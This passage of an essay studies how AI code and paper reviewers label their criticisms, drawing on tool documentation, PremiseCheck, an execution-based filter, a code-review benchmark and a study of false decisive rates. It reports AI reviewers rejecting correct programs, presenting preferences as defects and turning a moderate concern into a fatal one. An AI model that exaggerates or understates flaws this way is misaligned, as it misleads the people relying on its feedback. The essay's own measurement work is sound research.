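Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would answer this question, giving some programmers labeled comments and others the same comments without labels. Existing studies mostly record which kinds of comments programmers act on. *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025) examined AI comments at the software company Atlassian. The researchers sorted the comments by type after the tool had posted them. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that programmers changed their code in response to 36 to 43 percent of the comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, and to a smaller share of those on design.

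These rates don't show the effect of a label, because the researchers assigned the types afterwards. Readability comments may have done as well as they did because many take seconds to carry out, while a design comment can take days.

A higher rate of fixes isn't always better. *Understanding developer analyzer interactions in code reviews* points out that programmers may ignore a tool's comment because it doesn't apply, they misunderstood it, or they think it doesn't matter enough. A clear label could prevent a misunderstanding and might change a programmer's mind about importance. But if the advice doesn't apply, the programmer is right to ignore it, and a label that led them to follow it would make the code worse.

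An experiment on labels should include both real defects and preferences. The labels work if programmers fix more of the defects and feel free to decline the preferences. The researchers should also record replies, because someone who replies "I'd rather keep `x`" has considered the comment and made a choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Overlooked Code Review Comments in OSS Projects*, count a comment as overlooked only if the programmer neither changed the code nor answered.

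### Clutter and hidden comments

All this makes feedback longer. The rewritten comment on the divisor is several times as long as "You might consider handling short lists", and few people would want to read a review with four tags on each of 20 comments. Conventional Comments itself warns that a long list of tags makes a comment harder to read. In a post about its code reviewer, OpenAI says that people bypass noisy systems, and that it accepted finding somewhat fewer flaws in return for more reliable comments.

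Reviewers can show which comments are checkable and which are opinion without adding much text. Anthropic suggests starting a review with a tally such as "2 factual, 4 style", and reporting at most five nits, with a count of the rest. GitHub's Copilot groups similar comments, so it suggests a better variable name once instead of everywhere the name occurs. A reviewer of an essay could put the comments under three headings, "Please correct", "Worth considering" and "Your choice", which add six words. The middle heading is needed for the remark about the counterexample, which doesn't fit in a tally of facts and style.

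Other ways of reducing clutter depend on the labels being right. CodeRabbit's "Quiet" setting moves less important comments into collapsed sections, where the programmer can still open them. Google's Gemini Code Assist doesn't post comments below a chosen severity, which is MEDIUM by default. The build tool project Bazel sets it to CRITICAL. If Gemini found the divisor bug but rated it HIGH, Bazel's programmers would never see the comment, though a careful reader might have recognized the defect despite the understated rating.

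### Skipping everything marked as opinion

Users may also learn to ignore any comment labeled "opinion." This does little harm when the comment is purely a preference, and labels are partly meant to let people skip such comments.

Skipping expert judgments is riskier, because they can point to real weaknesses. A scheme with only "fact" and "opinion" puts the historian's remark under "opinion", along with the reviewer's preferences about verbs. Reviewers can reduce the risk by separating judgments from preferences and explaining what depends on each judgment, as in "your argument depends on this example".

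Some users will skip points marked as opinion. Atlassian's programmers acted less often on comments about design, where reviewers rely heavily on judgment, even though nobody had marked those comments as opinion. The programmers may have given judgment less weight, or the design changes may have been more work.

### When a wrong label is worse than none

The most serious objection to labels is that people may trust them and stop reading closely. If a model puts the divisor bug under "style", a programmer who would have thought about an unlabeled comment may skip it. An overstated preference can cause trouble too, especially if software acts on the label. CodeRabbit has added a setting that lets a script stop when a review contains a "major" or "critical" finding, so a preference labeled "major" could hold up a release.

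How accurate labels have to be depends on what users do with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an author without labels overlooks 20 percent of the real defects in a review. With labels, the author overlooks 5 percent of the defects marked as defects and 90 percent of those marked as opinion. If *e* is the share of real defects that the reviewer marks as opinion, the author overlooks this share of all the defects:

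0.90*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*) = 0.05 + 0.85*e*

This is less than 20 percent only if *e* is below about 18 percent. If the tool hides everything marked as opinion, the author overlooks all of those defects instead of 90 percent, and the limit falls to about 16 percent. A careful author who would overlook only 10 percent without labels has less to gain from them, so *e* must be below about 6 percent. The calculation ignores the time labels save, which may matter more to someone with 20 comments to read.

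Feedback without labels can still mislead users, because they then judge by the wording, and "you might consider" can mislead them just as "style" can. Stating the grounds for a criticism offers some protection in both cases. A programmer who reads "Style: the function returns 3.33 for 4 and 6, with n set to 3" can see that something is wrong with the label. A programmer who reads only "Low: consider handling short lists" has nothing to check the label against.

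The grounds a model gives for a criticism can also be wrong. It may cite a rule that isn't in the style guide, or report an output without having run the function. The programmer can check by opening the guide or running the code, which takes less time than arguing about whether a name is "incorrect". Software could do some of this checking before the programmer sees the comment.

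## How can mislabeled criticism be caught and counted?

Some software already checks criticisms before anyone acts on them. *PremiseCheck* tests whether comments on scientific papers are true, and a filter by Jin and Chen tests whether code that a model has rejected is wrong. Both target false alarms, not wrong labels, but a false premise or a pointless fix can also be a sign that a reviewer has presented a preference as a defect.

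### Splitting a comment into premises

*PremiseCheck* uses two models. GPT-5.5 rewrites the comment, and a much cheaper model called Jev, which produces no text, estimates the probability that a statement is true of a document. One reviewer in the test set complained that a paper's motivation was unclear. The system handled the comment like this:

1. GPT-5.5 read the comment, but not the paper, and wrote out two statements that the comment relied on. One was that the paper doesn't make its motivation clear.
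2. Jev estimated whether the paper alone could settle each statement, and the statement about the motivation qualified. A statement such as "method Y is a standard baseline" depends on general knowledge, and would look false if Jev had to judge it "according to the paper".
3. Jev read the paper and gave the statement about the motivation a probability of 0.04.
4. The system gave the whole comment the score of its weakest premise, 0.04.

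An expert had also marked the comment as a factual error, because the authors do state a motivation for their analysis. But the reviewer may have meant that the motivation was hard to follow, and quoting the paper can't refute that judgment.

The version for natural-science reviews handles this more carefully. GPT-5.5 sorts the statements into claims about the paper, general knowledge and opinions, and is instructed to treat evaluations such as "X is limited" as opinions. Jev checks only the claims about the paper, unless there are none. "The motivation is unclear" would probably count as an opinion under these instructions. The system uses the sorting only to decide what to check, but a developer could also use it to find opinions that reviewers worded as facts.

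### What the scores are good for

The developers tested the system on ReviewFact, their collection of 9,267 review comments on 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgments from three earlier studies. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen comment with a factual error lower than a randomly chosen correct one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

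| Field of the papers | PremiseCheck | GPT-5.5 given the paper and the whole comment | Cost of PremiseCheck relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 63.0 | 63.2 | 51% |
| Machine learning | 68.7 | 66.9 | 47% |
| Natural science | 67.5 | 67.8 | 47% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and the results for machine learning and natural science are based on only 46 and 65 errors. Splitting the comments made the cheap model, Jev, useful. When it judged whole comments on language-technology papers, it scored 49.9, no better than guessing.

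Scores in the 60s are too low for software to delete or relabel comments by itself. Only 4.8 percent of the language-technology comments contained a factual error. When the developers flagged the most suspicious 5 percent, they caught errors two to three times as often as random flagging would have. About 30 to 45 of the 323 flagged comments contained errors, so at least 85 percent were correct. Most of the 308 errors went unflagged.

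The scores are more useful for choosing what a person should check first. In a simulation, the system scored all the comments in each review together. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper turned up an error in 40 percent of the papers that had one, compared with 29 percent when GPT-5.5 did the scoring. *PremiseCheck* also shows which premise seems false, so the person can check one statement instead of rereading the paper.

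Seeing the flagged premise helps readers catch the system's mistakes. One reviewer pointed out that Section 1 of a paper didn't cite CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Jev gave this statement a 0.04 probability of being true, probably because the paper cited CLIP in Section 4. The authors agreed with the reviewer and added the citation. Anyone who saw the flagged premise could have checked it by looking at Section 1.

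### Errors of fact and errors of judgment

To label the natural-science comments, the developers needed to know why experts had called some of them incorrect. Two developers independently used the experts' explanations to sort 178 such comments into errors of fact, errors of judgment (such as an unreasonable request) and unclear cases. Their agreement on whether an error was factual had a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

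The two annotators gave the same label to 140 of the 178 comments. They disagreed about whether an error was factual or a matter of judgment in only 17 cases, and their other disagreements involved the "unclear" label. This suggests that people can usually separate the two kinds of error, at least when an expert has explained what is wrong. Sorting comments without an explanation would probably be harder. Both annotators had also helped to create the system.

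*PremiseCheck* performed poorly on errors of judgment. An unreasonable request can consist entirely of true statements about the paper, so checking each premise won't expose it. When the developers counted every natural-science comment that the experts had called incorrect, in fact or judgment, PremiseCheck's AUROC fell to 53.5, and GPT-5.5 reached only 57.8. On a small set of machine-learning comments with 16 errors, PremiseCheck scored 59.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5.

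### Running the proposed fix

A reviewer of code can provide stronger evidence because the code can be run. Jin and Chen found that models rejected many correct programs, especially when asked to propose a fix. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, their filter tests the criticism by running both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

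| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, since the fix would break it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice; keeps the rejection if the matter is still unresolved |

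Suppose a model rejects the averaging function with the wrong divisor and proposes dividing by `min(n, len(x))`. On the readings 4 and 6 with n set to 3, the original fails and the fix passes, so the filter keeps the rejection. Now suppose the programmer has already corrected the divisor, but a model wrongly claims that the function crashes on short lists and proposes returning 0 for them. That fix fails the same test, so the filter accepts the programmer's version.

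The next table averages the results for the five models that Jin and Chen tested.

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before and after | Buggy programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false alarms on every benchmark, and the models accepted only slightly more buggy programs. Small changes in these figures may be noise. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of buggy HumanEval programs accepted fell from 7.8 to 6.4 percent, although a filter that reconsiders only rejections can't lower that share.

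Filtering was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The benchmarks came with tests that the correct programs were known to pass. A programmer who had such tests could run them without asking a model. Without them, the filter would depend on tests written by a model, which might misread the requirement in the same way as the reviewer. Jin and Chen also tested only small Python functions, which are much easier to run in isolation than a change to a large project.

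### What the two methods leave out

Neither method measures whether a comment presents its point as an error or a suggestion. "You may want to revisit the date" and "The date is wrong" rely on the same premise, so *PremiseCheck* should score them about equally. *PremiseCheck* also checks claims about a paper mainly against that paper, so it could confirm that the treaty essay gives the year as 1918 but would need outside knowledge to determine that the year is wrong.

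The filter doesn't catch understated defects, because it runs only after a model has rejected the code. A developer could also apply it to optional suggestions. If the reviewer writes "you might consider handling short lists" and attaches a fix, running both versions would show that the original fails and the fix passes. The tool could then relabel the suggestion as a defect. Jin and Chen didn't try this, and it would work only for suggestions that come with code.

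The filter might also catch some overstated preferences. If a model rejects the averaging function because "`x` is an incorrect variable name", renaming the list leaves every output unchanged, so the filter accepts the original. But the filter would also accept the original if the name broke the team's style guide, or if the fix made the function faster or easier to maintain, because identical outputs prove only that the complaint isn't about what the function returns.

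Neither method can settle an expert judgment, such as the historian's remark about the Treaty of Frankfurt, or determine how serious a real flaw is and whether the author has to correct it.

### Counting wrong labels

Counting mislabeled criticism requires knowing whether each comment reports a real defect or a preference, and how the reviewer worded it. Faithful calibration supplies neither fact, because it compares the wording with the model's confidence. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 comments, 40 about real defects and 60 about preferences. It words 10 of the defects as optional and 15 of the preferences as defects.

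| True status | Worded as a defect | Worded as optional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defect | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Preference | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The reviewer words 10 of 40 defects as optional and 15 of 60 preferences as defects, so both error rates are 25 percent. But a user sees only the wording, so the error rates they face are different: 15 of the 45 points worded as defects are preferences (33 percent), and 10 of the 55 worded as optional are defects (18 percent).

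The difference matters because the user's figures depend on how many defects there are to report. If the same reviewer comments on better work, with 20 defects and 80 preferences, and still mislabels 25 percent of each, it will word 15 defects and 20 preferences as defects. More than half of its apparent defects are then preferences, although its error rates have not changed. Only 5 of the 65 points it words as optional are defects, about 8 percent. A developer comparing two reviewers should use the separate error rates for defects and preferences, while a user deciding whether to read the optional points needs to know how many of them are defects.

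A hundred comments are also too few to estimate the rates precisely. If 10 of 40 defects are understated, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 14 to 40 percent. The true range could be wider because comments in the same review often share a cause.

Different people should judge whether a criticism identifies an error or a preference and how the criticism is worded. A grader who does both may take "you might consider handling short lists" for a preference because it sounds like one, and the understated defect would go uncounted. Instead, one grader could run the function and decide whether it has a bug, while another reads only the comment and decides whether it makes the change sound optional.

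### Counting false alarms separately

The table has no category for criticisms that are wrong. Suppose the reviewer also reports 20 flaws that don't exist, wording 16 as defects and four as optional. That brings the total worded as defects to 61, of which only 30 are real, so each has about an even chance of being worth fixing.

False alarms need their own row because a better label can't correct them. If a researcher counted them as preferences, the reviewer would appear to overstate 39 percent of its preferences (31 of 80) instead of 25 percent. The developer might then train the model to write "I would prefer" more often, which would fix the 15 overstated preferences but leave the 16 false alarms wrong.

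The table also needs a row for expert judgments and a third column for points worded as advice. Otherwise, a grader could count an honestly labeled judgment as an error.

Defects that the reviewer never mentioned don't belong in the table, because there is no wording to judge. A researcher can count them by planting errors, as in the test with the treaty's date. If the work contained 50 defects and the reviewer mentioned 40, it missed 20 percent, regardless of how it labeled those 40.

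### A benchmark that ignores the label

The code review benchmark by Pereira and colleagues counts some of these things. Its main test uses 174 past changes to Python projects, each of which introduced a known bug. AI judges label a comment a "bug hit" if it is about the known bug, a "valid suggestion" if it is useful in another way, and "noise" if it is incorrect, irrelevant or impossible to act on. The benchmark reports the share of known bugs found and the share of comments that aren't noise. The first four systems in the table revised their own reviews before submitting them.

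| System | Known bugs found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

These scores don't depend on how the reviewer labeled a comment. The researchers asked the first four systems to rate each finding high, medium or low in severity, but gave the judges only the file, the line and the text of the comment. A reviewer that found a serious bug and rated it "low" would get full credit for finding it. The judges also weren't told to mark a comment down if its wording made a bug sound optional.

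Overstated preferences can also get credit. Pereira and colleagues told the same four systems to report bugs, not matters of style, so anything a system reported was presented as a bug. If a system still criticized a variable name, the judges could class the comment as a valid suggestion and count it as useful. Readers can't tell from the scores how often this happened, because the valid suggestion category also includes correct reports of other bugs.

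The number of comments labeled "noise" isn't a count of false alarms either. In one example, GPT-5.2 warned that if the project still supported old versions of Python, some code would fail on them. A human annotator labeled this noise, though the warning may have been true but irrelevant. The researchers also told the judges to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, so some false alarms may have been labeled suggestions.

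The share of comments counted as useful depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 41.7 percent of the same comments useful. People also disagreed. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into groups, pairs of them agreed on between 48 and 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority on 71.7 percent, and most of its errors were bug hits that it labeled as suggestions. An AI judge can therefore understate a defect even when the reviewer reported it plainly.

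Researchers could score labels using the existing reviews. Each known bug and each comment from the first four systems already has a severity rating, so researchers could count how often a system rated a serious bug "low". To measure understated defects, graders would also have to decide whether each comment that identifies a known bug makes the correction sound optional. The best systems found only about 57 of the 174 bugs, so the resulting rate would be rough.

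### Severity inferred from wording

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Ming Jin, 2026) examines how much weight AI reviewers give to their criticisms. It covers 48 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences, half accepted and half rejected, and four AI review systems, some of which ran on both Claude Opus and GPT-4o. The study matches each AI criticism with any human criticism of the same problem, and records how the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, treated the human criticism after the paper's authors replied.

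The main measure is the false decisive rate, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms of accepted papers that it presents as decisive, meaning grounds for rejection. The study assumes that accepted papers have no decisive flaws. The rate ranged from 10 to 55 percent across the six combinations of system and model. One system running on Claude Opus treated 49 percent of its criticisms as decisive on accepted papers and 52 percent on rejected ones, so its use of the label barely distinguished the two groups. On rejected papers, at most 36 percent of a system's decisive criticisms matched a flaw that the area chair also considered decisive.

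A low rate can be misleading if a reviewer surrounds a few inflated criticisms with many minor ones. The system with a 10 percent rate reached 28 percent when Ming Jin counted only its three most severe criticisms of each paper, which an author is likely to read first.

In one case, a human reviewer noted that a paper's main measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate concern that the authors resolved. The AI reviewer claimed that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", and treated this as fatal. This changed the substance of the criticism as well as its tone, because a missing proof that the method works became a claim that it doesn't. In another case, a human reviewer cautiously suggested that part of a test "may be unfamiliar to some models", while the AI reviewer called the same issue a fundamental confound.

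Only one of the four systems labels the severity of its criticisms directly. For the others, a language model inferred severity from the structure of the review, any scores and the strength of the language. Wording that misstates severity can still be detected, because the area chair's treatment of the problem doesn't depend on how the AI worded it. If the AI calls a resolved concern "fundamental", the strong word raises the inferred severity, and comparing it with the area chair's treatment reveals the exaggeration.

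The method could also expose understatement. Suppose an area chair rejects a paper because its test data leaked into the training data, and an AI reviewer writes only that the authors "may want to double-check the data split". The soft wording would probably lead to a low severity rating, which the study would record as too low. The reviewer would still get full credit in the separate count of decisive flaws found, because that count ignores severity.

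The method is less reliable when the cues conflict. If the remark about the data split appears under the heading "reasons for rejection", the heading may lead the model to rate it as decisive, in which case the data won't show that the remark was worded softly. The area chair can also be wrong. If an accepted paper has a fatal flaw that everyone else overlooked, an AI reviewer that describes it accurately will get a higher false decisive rate.

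The method also cannot identify a preference. It records severity but not the kind of claim, so "the paper should use the active voice" and a false claim about the data could both appear as unmatched criticisms rated too severe. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher could have graders rate each criticism twice, once as the AI wrote it and once rewritten without hedges, intensifiers or headings. If graders rated the original, "you may want to double-check the data split", as minor and the rewrite, "the test data may have leaked into the training data", as fatal, the wording would account for the difference.
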